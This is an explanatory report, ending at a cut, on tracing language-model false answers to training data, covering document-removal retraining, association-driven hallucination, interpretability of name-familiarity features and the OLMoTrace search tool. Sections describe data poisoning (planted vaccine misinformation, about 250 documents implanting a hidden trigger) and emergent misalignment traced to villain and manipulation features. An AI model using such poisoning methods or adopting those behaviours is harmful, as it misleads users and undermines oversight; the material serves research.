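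Nadkarni and colleagues first replaced the documents that mention both names in a fact, which made up between 0.5 and 4.7 percent of the text in one stretch of training. Accuracy on these facts fell, but it stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the score for always choosing the most common answer. When they instead replaced every document that mentions either name, between 17.3 and 43.7 percent of the text, the model no longer learned the facts at all. Answers to other questions barely changed, so the loss was not a general decline. Documents with both names clearly help, but a model can learn the answer from a stretch of text that has none. It may have partly learned the answer in earlier stretches, or combined several documents that each mention one of the names.

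They ran a similar experiment on exam questions, which often have no pair of names to search for. For each question they replaced the 1,000 documents that best matched its keywords. The table gives accuracy in percent on questions that the model had just learned to answer.

| Test | Model size | Rerun on original text | Rerun with matching documents replaced | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
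| MMLU (57 subjects) | 1 billion | 89.8 | 76.0 | 26.9 |
| MMLU | 7 billion | 84.8 | 46.8 | 26.9 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 1 billion | 88.7 | 70.2 | 27.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 7 billion | 78.0 | 65.3 | 27.6 |
| SciQ (science) | 1 billion | 89.8 | 48.3 | 25.0 |
| SciQ | 7 billion | 80.6 | 50.6 | 25.0 |

Scores may have remained high partly because keyword search finds the wrong documents. When the researchers used GPT-5 to judge samples of the matches, the share with enough information to answer the question ranged from 9.8 to 61.3 percent, depending on the test and the search method.

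In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-type models on 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text or 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. For each fact a model had learned, they deleted every sentence containing both names in the fact. If a name had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also deleted the sentences that contained it without the other. They then retrained from scratch, so earlier training could not explain what the model still knew.

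On facts with at least ten joint mentions in the original text, accuracy fell only from 18.8 to 15.1 percent for the openly licensed text and from 20.5 to 17.3 percent for Wikipedia. Random guessing would score 0.1 percent or less, because a fact counted as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first for three different wordings. The method worked much better on grammar. After the researchers deleted sentences that correctly used words such as "anymore" after a negation, accuracy at telling correct uses of these words from incorrect ones fell from 86 to 54 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

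The small net change in facts learned combines larger losses and gains. Sindlinger and colleagues report that the model trained on the reduced openly licensed text lacked 52 facts that the original model had learned. If they used the same criterion throughout, the original model had learned about 113 of the 601 facts tested, so the new model lacked almost half of those and had learned about 30 others. The researchers explain such gains by competition between answers. Once they had removed "Warsaw", for instance, it no longer competed as an answer to questions about other capitals, and the model could answer "Prague" for the Czech Republic. If so, true sentences about Poland had helped cause a false answer about the Czech Republic, and a search of the training text for errors about the Czech Republic would not have found them.

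The search may have missed some ways of naming the people and places in the facts that survived. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite work by Christoph and colleagues, who found that models recalled facts without any matching sentence in the training data and attributed this to common answers and related facts. For example, a model might guess that someone with a Polish name was born in Warsaw. The guess will often be right, but it will be wrong for a person from Kraków, even if no training document contains that error.

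Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, went further and removed nearly all names from the training text. A program replaced the names of people, places, organizations and the like with placeholders such as PERSON184, using the same placeholder each time a name recurred within a document. It left dates and numbers unchanged and missed about 10 to 13 percent of the names. The researchers trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the names had been removed. In a pair with 1.7 billion parameters each, trained on 2.5 billion tokens, the ordinary model answered 34.7 percent of the questions in LAMA, a test of simple facts, and the model trained without names answered 3.9 percent.

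Part of this drop follows from the set-up, because Cohen and colleagues also replaced the names in the test questions, and nobody can say where PERSON184 was born without further information. Their results with a search tool are more informative about false answers, because the model gets passages to answer from. On questions that people had typed into Google, the passages did not support 21.5 percent of the ordinary model's answers, compared with 13.2 percent for the model trained without names. Masking random words or shuffling names in the training text improved results only marginally, so the benefit did not come simply from altering the text. Some unsupported answers therefore seem to arise because a name triggers associations from training that compete with the passage in the prompt.

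### Strong associations that override true ones

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, make this competition the centre of their account. They consider subsequences of the prompt, meaning any selection of its tokens in their original order, with or without gaps. The association between a subsequence *s* and some words *a* in the answer is

Ψ(*a*, *s*) = log [ *P*(*a* in the answer | *s* in the prompt) / *P*(*a* in the answer) ].

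The value is zero if *s* does not change how often *a* appears, and positive if *s* makes *a* more likely. If the associations act independently, their sum is the total effect of a prompt. A hallucination occurs when the total for a false continuation exceeds the total for the true one.

In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the prompt describes a successful singer who was born in New York and whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo would be a correct answer, but OLMo-7B, an early OLMo model, named singers born elsewhere. When the researchers added that the singer had never watched *The Lion King*, "Elton John" became more likely. Elton John wrote songs for that film, and the word "never" did not cancel the association.

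An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose each name appears in 1 percent of all answers. Mentioning the film makes Elton John eight times as likely, and mentioning New York makes him half as likely. New York makes Elvis Crespo three times as likely, and the film has no effect on him. Adding the logarithms of these factors is the same as multiplying them, so Elton John gets 1 × 8 × 0.5 = 4 percent and Elvis Crespo gets 1 × 3 = 3 percent. The model ranks the wrong singer higher even though it has learned the right association between Crespo and New York. Without the film, Elton John would fall to 0.5 percent, below Crespo's 3 percent.

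To find the words responsible for a real hallucination, Sun and colleagues make 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with similar ones, and record which variants still produce the hallucination. They then search for the subsequence with the highest Ψ, starting from single tokens, adding one at a time, and keeping the 20 best candidates at each length. To test the subsequence they find, they insert it into new contexts, some written by other language models and some made of random tokens, and count how often the hallucination recurs.

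A Llama model with 70 billion parameters produced the false words again in 46.5 percent of cases on average when the subsequence contained half of the prompt's tokens. The best of the older methods, which score each token within the original prompt, reached 19.8 percent. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 42.5 and 27.5 percent.

The procedure also works on a model that outsiders can only send prompts to. When asked to summarize a scientific paper from a link, GPT-4o instead described the paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for training neural networks. The responsible subsequence consisted of pieces of the link, including "1410", the start of the linked paper's number. GPT-4o still named the Adam paper when the researchers surrounded a similar link with random tokens and changed the last digits. The Adam paper's number begins with "1412", and the model receives "141" as a single token,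 which may be why it confuses the two.

Sun and colleagues then checked whether such associations match the training data. OLMo-7B's training text, Dolma, is public and has about 400 million documents. For each subsequence, they calculated the share of documents containing it that also contain the false words, and compared this with how often the subsequence reproduced the hallucination. The correlation was 0.72. They suggest that frequent combinations dominate because training adjusts the model more for common patterns than for rare but true associations.

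The researchers changed only the prompts, so this is good evidence about the prompts but weaker evidence about the training text. Two phrases can appear in the same document because both belong to a popular topic, and the model may have learned from the topic instead. Nadkarni and colleagues did change an association in the training text, though it concerned pronouns rather than facts. They used sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and asked the model which person the pronoun refers to. OLMo 2 was more accurate when the pronoun fitted the stereotype of the profession. The researchers then swapped the gender of pronouns in training documents that mention these professions and repeated a short stretch of training. The difference in accuracy shrank for both model sizes and for professions with either male or female stereotypes, so in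 this case at least, an association in the data was a cause of the wrong answers.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

A developer can also create errors after pretraining by teaching the model facts it doesn't already know. Gekhman and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using Google's PaLM 2-M and short factual questions. They asked the model each question many times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

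The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including some it could previously answer, and its accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had learned. Stopping training early prevented most of this decline, because the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then. A plausible explanation is that a model trained to give answers it has no basis for learns to do the same on other questions. If so, the source of a false answer would be very hard to find by searching the training data, because the responsible examples could all be true and about unrelated subjects.

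How the examples present new facts may also matter. In the 2026 paper *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, researchers taught a model one fact and then ten more, either by repeating a single statement of each or by giving varied examples. They did this for 24 original facts, with three runs each. The model correctly answered 8 to 9 percent of questions about the original fact when the ten later facts came as repeated statements, compared with 44 to 48 percent when they came as varied examples. How the model had learned the original fact made little difference.

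These figures concern the loss of a newly taught fact, so they do not replicate Gekhman and colleagues' result about facts from pretraining. But they suggest that the damage depends on the form of the training examples as well as on how unfamiliar the facts are. In the same study, a sentence stating the original fact can remain more probable than before training even when the model no longer answers questions about the fact. Someone who measures only the probability of that sentence could wrongly conclude that the model can still use the fact.

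Training on unfamiliar questions can also make a model more cautious if the examples teach it to say that it doesn't know. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned their models on one half of a question set and tested them on the other half. Wherever a model was wrong, they changed the answer in the training example to "I don't know the answer", and then fine-tuned the model again. After this training, an average of 52.7 percent of the answers the ordinary models gave were correct, compared with 41.6 percent when a confidence threshold was used to decide whether to answer. But the models again lost correct answers as they became more cautious, and the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 24.9 to 19.9 percent.

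### Planted medical falsehoods

The errors described so far did not require false training text. To test the effect of false text, a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* by Alber and colleagues added AI-written medical misinformation to The Pile, a public text collection that developers have often used for training. According to the passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 percent, with false claims about vaccines. This took 2,000 articles and increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8 percent.

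*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that the models' scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. A developer who relied on those benchmarks would not have noticed the problem. Alber and colleagues also built a filter that compares a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9 percent of the harmful statements, and 81.3 percent of the statements it flagged were harmful. Such a filter can stop a false statement from reaching a patient, but it does not identify the article that caused it. The 4.8 percent figure covers harmful output in general and does not separate repeated planted claims from new misinformation of the same kind.

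Anyone searching a training collection needs to know whether the effect depends on the share of false text or on the number of false documents. If the share matters, it would take about 118,000 articles of the same length to reach 0.001 percent of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens. If the number matters, 2,000 articles would be enough, or less than 0.00002 percent of the text. The figures for 2,000 articles in 100 billion tokens don't show which is true, because they come from a single amount of training text.

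Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment in October 2025 that tested whether the effect of planted documents depends on their number or on their share of the training text. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text, and planted the same number of documents in each model's text. About 250 documents were enough to produce a hidden behaviour in models of every size, even though they made up a much smaller share of the largest model's text. This suggests that the effect depends on the number of documents rather than their share.

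However, the behaviour was to produce gibberish after a particular phrase, and ordinary text contains nothing that would teach the model otherwise. A false claim about vaccines, by contrast, is contradicted by many true statements. The results on associations suggest that for such claims, the ratio of false to true documents on the same subject may matter more than the number of false documents or their share of the whole collection. If so, a single wrong page might be enough to teach a model the wrong birthday for an obscure person, while a false claim about a common vaccine would need many. None of these experiments varied that ratio directly.

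### From an experiment to a single error

These experiments can establish a cause because the researchers know exactly what they changed. However, the results are much less reliable for a single answer than for averages over many questions. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even when they repeated the same stretch of training with the same text in the same order, which they attribute to small variations in how the processors share the work. The researchers selected the questions in the table above because the model had answered them correctly, but reruns on the original text reproduced only 78 to 90 percent of those correct answers. A retraining test on a single answer therefore needs several runs of each version.

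To repeat a stretch of training, researchers need the text used, the checkpoint from just before that stretch, the exact settings and the internal state of the training program. Outsiders can get all of these only for fully open models. They can train an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-V3 further, but they cannot rerun its pretraining with a page removed.

Public text collections can partly substitute for secret training text. Kandpal and colleagues compared five collections and found that facts common in one are usually common in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. They used a public collection to estimate the number of relevant documents in GPT-3's training text, which is secret. An outsider could use the same method to show that Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday is probably rare in DeepSeek's training text, which makes an invented date more likely. But the estimate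 could not show whether the text included a particular page with the date 15 June.

An outsider also cannot infer the cause from the kind of error, because a wrong birthday could come from a false page, from an association with someone else of the same name or from fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts. DeepSeek itself could retrain the model without a suspected page, but an unchanged answer would not rule the page out. Sindlinger and colleagues found that a model could still learn many facts after they removed every sentence they had matched to those facts.

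## Looking inside the model when it gives a false answer

An outsider who has DeepSeek-V3's weights but not its training text can still examine how the model computes a date when asked for Kalai's birthday. They don't have to rely on the model's own explanation of its answer, which may not match what it computed. Most research of this kind has used smaller models, and it has found a mechanism that explains some invented answers.

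### Activations, features and steering

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers in each list. Components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and components called MLPs transform the information already in each token's list. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final token into scores for the possible next tokens.

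A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning, because the model uses it for many unrelated purposes. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *b* + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *a<sub>j</sub>* *d<sub>j</sub>*.

Here *x* is the list of activations, *b* is a constant, *d<sub>j</sub>* is a fixed pattern (or direction), and *a<sub>j</sub>* is the strength of that pattern. Training penalizes the autoencoder for inaccurate reconstructions and for using many patterns at once, so most strengths are zero for any given token. Researchers call each pattern a feature and label it by reading the texts in which it is most active.

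A label describes only what a feature tends to occur with. To test whether the feature affects the answer, researchers steer the model, which means that they add some amount *α* of the pattern while the model is running,

*x*<sub>new</sub> = *x* + *α* *d<sub>j</sub>*,

and check whether the output changes. A negative *α* weakens the feature.

### How a familiar name can lead to a false answer

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that distinguish names a model has facts about from names it doesn't. They had Gemma 2 models complete facts about basketball players, movies, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown names, and kept the features that best separated the two groups across all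 four categories. One feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another on the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent *20 Angry Men*.

The researchers then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown names. The model declined some of them without steering and almost all of them when the researchers added the unknown-name feature, which also made it decline a question about a famous basketball player. When they altered the weights so that no component could write to this feature, the model declined far less often. The model normally declined to answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player, but it invented facts about him when they added the known-name feature.

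Ferrando and colleagues also found part of the mechanism behind this. Certain attention heads in later layers carry facts from the name to the position where the model produces its answer. These heads attend less to unknown names, and adding the unknown-name feature makes them attend less even to known names.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic described a fuller version of the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features that are easier to interpret than the model's own components. For a given prompt, they mapped which features strengthened or suppressed others, then tested the map by changing features in the original model.

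Claude declines to answer by default. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologizes and says that it has no definitive record of such a person. A group of "can't answer" features promotes this reply, and the features that activate this group are active in almost any chat. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this effect. The default seems to come from post-training, because the same model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" when the text was not in the chat format.

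A familiar name switches the default off. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features related to him activate a group of "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and Claude answers "Basketball". When the researchers artificially strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

The false answer arises when the name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. Several "known answer" features suppressed Claude's default of declining to answer, though they were less active than for Jordan. When the researchers weakened these features substantially, Claude declined to answer. It also declined, without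 any intervention, to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's less famous authors.

Kalai's name appears on many papers, but his birthday may appear on few pages or none, so DeepSeek-V3 could have gone wrong in the same way. Researchers could use the model's weights to test this.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their examples come from these successes. Some interventions also failed. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interesting effects required strengths far above those in the original prompts.

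### Tests of the mechanism in 2026

Such high strengths are a problem because strong enough steering can change an answer through a mechanism that the model does not normally use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested Ferrando and colleagues' two features for this problem. They first reproduced the original effect, raising the share of declined questions from 33 to 79 percent by steering with the unknown-name feature. When they then set the feature to a value near the top of its normal range at the last token of the name, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. A value beyond the normal range at the same token raised the share by 12 points.

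They also used pairs of names for the same thing. The model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when a question used a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when it used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying all the activations at the end of the common name into the prompt with the alias recovered 10.6 points of this gap, but copying only the known-name feature recovered nothing. The relevant information is therefore in those activations but not in this single feature.

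Che and Li got larger effects with a direction they calculated by subtracting the average activations for known names from those for unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying this direction's value from questions about unknown names into questions about known names reproduced 89 percent of the difference in how often the model declined to answer. Removing the direction from questions about unknown names eliminated only 7 percent of the difference, perhaps because other components carry the same information. In Gemma 2 2B, copying reproduced 27 percent and removal eliminated 61 percent. If removing a component changes nothing, it therefore doesn't follow that the component played no part.

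In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B on questions about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a simple classifier could perfectly separate the two using the model's activations. One sparse-autoencoder feature was active on 88 percent of the invented names and none of the real ones, yet amplifying it by a factor of up to 50 did not make the model decline to answer more often.

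The recognition signal also exists in a newer and larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found a sparse autoencoder feature in this model that separates known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814. A simple classifier reached 0.887, which was not a statistically significant difference, so the sparse autoencoder offered no advantage for detection.

These tests support the finding that models represent whether a name is familiar. They count against the idea that a single feature controls whether the model answers or declines, at least in Gemma. They did not include Claude, in which Lindsey and colleagues described groups of interacting features, so that account remains plausible but has had less independent testing.

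Models also fail to decline for reasons other than familiar names. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that have no answer or whose supporting text is missing. They took the score of the most likely token that begins an answer and subtracted the score of the most likely token that begins an admission of ignorance. For one unanswerable question, the difference in Qwen 3.5 4B was 3.25, so at temperature 1 the answer token was about 26 times (*e*<sup>3.25</sup>) as likely as the admission token. On average, the models leaned towards answering on 27 percent of the unanswerable questions.

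Because each component adds to the activations, Nguyen and colleagues could split this difference into contributions from individual attention heads and MLPs. A median of about 5 percent of the components had a clear causal role. Those that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour declining come later and are often too weak to reverse the result. Moderately amplifying the later group reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6 to 19.7 percent but raised needless refusals from 32.0 to 41.5 percent.

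This order differs from Claude's, where declining is the default and recognizing a name suppresses it. Both accounts may be right, because the two studies used different models, methods and questions. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a false birthday for Kalai.

### From a feature back to the training text

Internal evidence can sometimes suggest which stage of training led to a false answer. Ferrando and colleagues found their features with sparse autoencoders trained on the base model, and the same features changed how often the chat model declined to answer. This suggests that the model learned to recognize names in pretraining and that post-training connected this recognition to declining. But even if an investigator showed that "known answer" features had led DeepSeek-V3 to guess Kalai's birthday, this would not reveal which pages in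 the training data had made the name familiar.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to trace features back to training documents for a broader kind of misbehaviour, called emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned on harmful advice in one field can start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. One explanation is that the model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, some of them malicious, and that the fine-tuning strengthens the features for the malicious ones.

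The researchers fine-tuned copies of four open-weight models on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and other copies on good answers in the same fields. They compared the average activity of each feature in the two versions, a technique that can also help audit preference data. Of the features that differed most, they chose those with labels suggesting sarcasm, manipulation or attempts to talk a model out of its rules. They then steered the well-behaved copies with each chosen feature, and another language model graded the answers. The steering rates in the table include only settings where at most 10 percent of answers were incoherent.

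| Model | Features chosen | Features that caused misaligned answers | Highest misaligned share from steering | Highest misaligned share from harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

Randomly selected features from the same pool almost never had this effect. In Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen, the highest share of misaligned answers they produced averaged 0.2 percent or less, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 percent for the chosen features. Weakening one feature in the misbehaving copies of Gemma 2 also reduced their share of misaligned answers to close to 1 percent. This is good evidence that the features can control the behaviour, though Che and Li's objection to strong steering applies here too.

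The developers of these models have not disclosed their pretraining text, so Vetter and colleagues instead searched one million web documents from the collection published with Olmo 3, divided equally among 24 topics. They ranked the documents by how strongly each activated 23 of the features. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and control, and sarcastic opinion posts.

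To check whether such documents could cause the misbehaviour, the researchers fine-tuned models on them. Training on a feature's 1,000 highest-ranking documents made that feature more active in 21 of 23 cases. But when they trained models on human-written documents turned into chat answers with the same content, at most 4.6 percent of the models' answers were misaligned, and in the run that reached 4.6 percent, 32 percent were incoherent. New questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the documents had more effect, with up to 10.8 percent of answers misaligned and 5 percent incoherent. For Gemma 3, training on question-and-answer pairs based on the selected documents produced 10.4 percent misaligned answers, compared with 4.0 percent for pairs based on random documents. The subject of the documents therefore mattered, but so did either their form or their having been written by a model.

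The stand-in can support a claim about the kind of text that activates these features. Web pages probably make up most of the models' real training text too, and Kandpal and colleagues' comparison of public collections suggests that material common in one is usually common in others. All four models therefore probably trained on many stories about villains. The stand-in can't show that a particular page was in the real training text, and because it is divided equally by topic, it doesn't reflect how common each kind of page was there.

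Having the real training text would not fully solve the problem, because a feature can respond strongly to a document that the model never trained on. The fine-tuning test shows that such documents can strengthen an existing feature, but not that they created it. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their attribution is correlational. They could not afford the direct test, which would be to add or remove such documents during pretraining or mid-training.

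Chen and colleagues did run a test of this type, on much smaller models and simpler components. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, adapted influence functions to estimate how a training example affects one internal component instead of the model's answer. The score of an example *z* is

−∇*L*(*z*)<sup>⊤</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*f*,

where −∇*L*(*z*) is the direction in which training on *z* pushes the component's parameters, ∇*f* is the direction that most strengthens the behaviour of interest, and *H*<sup>−1</sup> adjusts for the curvature of the training loss. An example scores highly if it pushes the component towards that behaviour.

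Chen and colleagues applied this mainly to induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If "A B" occurred earlier in the text and "A" appears again, these heads make "B" more likely. The researchers repeated part of the training of Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, whose training data is public. Excluding the highest-scoring examples, at most 10 percent of the total, delayed or weakened the heads, while excluding random examples had almost no effect. The highest-scoring examples included computer code, LaTeX markup and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg".

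The heads eventually reached similar strength with or without the highest-scoring examples. They continued to develop even when the researchers blocked learning from 95 percent of the examples in the period they studied. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training text as a whole determines whether the heads form, and that the high-scoring examples mostly affect how fast. If the features for familiar names develop in the same way, no short list of documents will explain why a model guesses instead of declining to answer.

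Results for induction heads alone cannot show whether Chen and colleagues' method would trace a false answer to its training data. Their retraining tests covered only two kinds of attention head, and their work on sparse-autoencoder features is preliminary. They ranked training examples for OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters but did not retrain those models. To apply the method to a false answer, researchers would need to identify the responsible component and have the model's training text. Outside researchers cannot do this for Gemma 2, Claude 3.5 Haiku or DeepSeek-V3 because they don't have the training text.

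## Matching outputs against published training text

When a developer publishes a model's training text, anyone can search it for the words of a false answer. For the best-known open models, they can do this on a web page in a few seconds. The search shows whether similar text exists in the training data, but not whether that text influenced the answer.

### Models with published training data

The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) are the main example. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues released the text for every stage from pretraining to reinforcement learning. They published both a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned pretraining text and the mix of about 6 trillion tokens that they selected from it for training. An investigator should search the mix, because a page in the pool may never have reached the model. The mix can contain the same page several times.

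Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published on 30 November 2026, presents the newest models in this line, five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, released with their training data, code and 1,707 checkpoints. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on one server with eight processors, so a university group could retrain it without a suspected text.

The future of Ai2's larger models is less certain. At least ten former Ai2 employees, including the core of the OLMo team, now work at Microsoft, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team*. GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reported that people familiar with the matter expected Ai2's main funder to favour practical applications over open foundation models. A spokesperson for the funder said Ai2's "work and mission remain the same".

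Other developers now publish larger models with their data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six models with up to 375 billion parameters, along with 380 checkpoints and 21.6 terabytes of pretraining data. Language models wrote about 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining data, however, so a match may lead only to another model's output, whose source is unknown. The developers also provide programs for regenerating the mid-training and post-training data, not the data itself. Where those programs use a language model to write text, a new run will produce different wording, so an exact search could miss text that K2-Horizon was trained on.

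The Swiss Apertus models have 8 and 70 billion parameters. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) state in *Apertus 1.5* that all the training datasets can be downloaded, and they also released the preference pairs. However, the developers trained the first version in a way that suppresses word-for-word memorization, so an exact search may find fewer matches in Apertus's answers, even where the model learned a claim from a particular page.

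*Puro-2B* (2026) lists several smaller models with open training recipes, including SmolLM3, Instella, OLMoE, YuLan-Mini and MiniCPM5. Instella and OLMoE come with their training data, while YuLan-Mini's developers document the data's composition at each phase.

In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) call a model fully open only if everything that went into it is public. This excludes a model built by fine-tuning someone else's open-weight model, even if the fine-tuning data is public. They compared recent small base models and listed the pretraining data of Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Granite 4.1 as undisclosed. On MMLU, a 57-subject test, Qwen3.5-4B scored 73.1 percent, and Olmo Hybrid 7B, the best model with public data in the comparison, scored 68.5 percent. At this size, the models that outsiders can trace are only somewhat weaker.

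### How OLMoTrace searches trillions of tokens

Ai2 launched OLMoTrace in April 2025 as a feature of its public chat site. When a user clicks a button under an answer, the program highlights phrases that occur word for word in the model's training data and lists the documents that contain them. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, it searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens from pretraining, mid-training and post-training (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025).

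Reading all of this text for every answer would take too long, so OLMoTrace uses an index called infini-gram. The index is a suffix array, which lists every position in the training text, sorted by the words that follow it, much as a dictionary sorts its entries. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other in the list. To find them, the program looks at the middle of the list, checks whether the phrase belongs before or after that point, and repeats this with the half where it belongs. Liu and colleagues split the index into 12 parts, each of which can be searched in about 40 such steps.

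For every token in the answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest phrase that starts there and also occurs in the training text. It searches once for the entire rest of the answer, rather than for one token, then two, then three, until nothing matches. The training text rarely contains all of that passage, but the search still finds where the passage would belong in the sorted list. The match is the longest opening that the passage shares with the entry just before or just after that place.

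Suppose the rest of the answer is "built for the 1962 World's Fair and painted green", and this part of the list contains three entries:

- built for the 1889 World's Fair in Paris
- built for the 1962 World's Fair in Seattle
- built for the army

The search text belongs between the first two entries, because 1889 comes before 1962 and "and" comes before "in". It shares its first three words with the entry above and its first six with the entry below, so the longest match is "built for the 1962 World's Fair". No other entry can share more words, since sorting would have placed it closer to the search text. The program can run the searches for all starting points at once because they are independent.

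The full procedure has five steps:

1. OLMoTrace finds the longest match from each starting point and discards any match that lies inside a longer one. A match may not continue past the end of a sentence or line, or begin or end in the middle of a word.
2. It keeps the matches that are least likely to be common phrases.
3. For each of these, it retrieves up to ten passages from the training data. If there are more than ten, it picks ten at random.
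4. It merges overlapping matches into one highlight, and passages from the same document into one entry.
5. It ranks the documents by how many words they share with the user's question and the model's answer, giving rare words more weight. Brighter colours mark the more relevant documents and the phrases found in them.

For the second step, OLMoTrace multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match,

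*P*(match) = *p*(*t*<sub>1</sub>) · *p*(*t*<sub>2</sub>) · … · *p*(*t<sub>n</sub>*),

where *p*(*t*) is the share of token *t* in the whole training text. It then keeps the *K* matches with the lowest values, where *K* is 5 percent of the number of tokens in the answer, rounded up. For an answer of 458 tokens, 5 percent is 22.9, so it keeps 23 matches.

Suppose, with invented frequencies, that a phrase has four common tokens that each make up 1 percent of the text. Its value is 10<sup>−8</sup>. A name of two tokens that each occur once in a million has a value of 10<sup>−12</sup>, so it ranks ahead of the longer phrase. Liu and colleagues first kept the longest matches, but these led to less relevant documents. The filter can also hide the detail that is wrong. A date such as "15 June" consists of common tokens, so in a long answer it may be left out unless it belongs to a longer match.

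Liu and colleagues timed the first three steps, which need the most computation, on 98 conversations from internal use at Ai2. The answers had 458 tokens on average, and the search took 4.46 seconds, most of it spent reading the disks. Each token requires 40 search steps in each of the index's 12 parts, and each step reads the disk twice, for a total of 960 reads. At 80,000 reads per second, 458 tokens would take 5.5 seconds, which is close to the measured time. The service runs on an ordinary cloud server with 64 virtual processors, 256 gigabytes of memory and 40 terabytes of disk.

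Building the index takes much more computing than searching it. For *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) needed 60,000 to 70,000 processor-hours to index Olmo 3's pretraining text, and the index takes up 52 terabytes.

### How relevant the documents are

Liu and colleagues asked an expert to rate, on a scale from 0 to 3, the top five documents for each of the 98 conversations. For a question about the symptoms of breast cancer, a passage about heart attacks would get a 0, one about cancer in general a 1, one about a side effect of breast cancer treatment a 2, and one about a symptom of breast cancer a 3. The first document in each list averaged 1.90, and the top five averaged 1.43.

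They then had GPT-4o rate documents on the same scale. It was slightly stricter than the expert, with averages of 1.73 and 1.28 for the same documents, but the two mostly agreed (a rank correlation of 0.73). They used its ratings to improve the settings, and the final version scored 1.82 for the first document and 1.50 for the top five. GPT-4o rated 55 percent of the top five documents 2 or 3, meaning they were on the right topic. That figure may be slightly too high, because GPT-4o's ratings had also guided the choice of settings.

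These ratings measure only whether a document is about the same subject as the conversation. A page that lists a false symptom of breast cancer could get a 3, and so could a page that contradicts the model's answer. A high score is therefore not evidence that the answer is true or that the model learned it from that page.

### Why a match is not a cause

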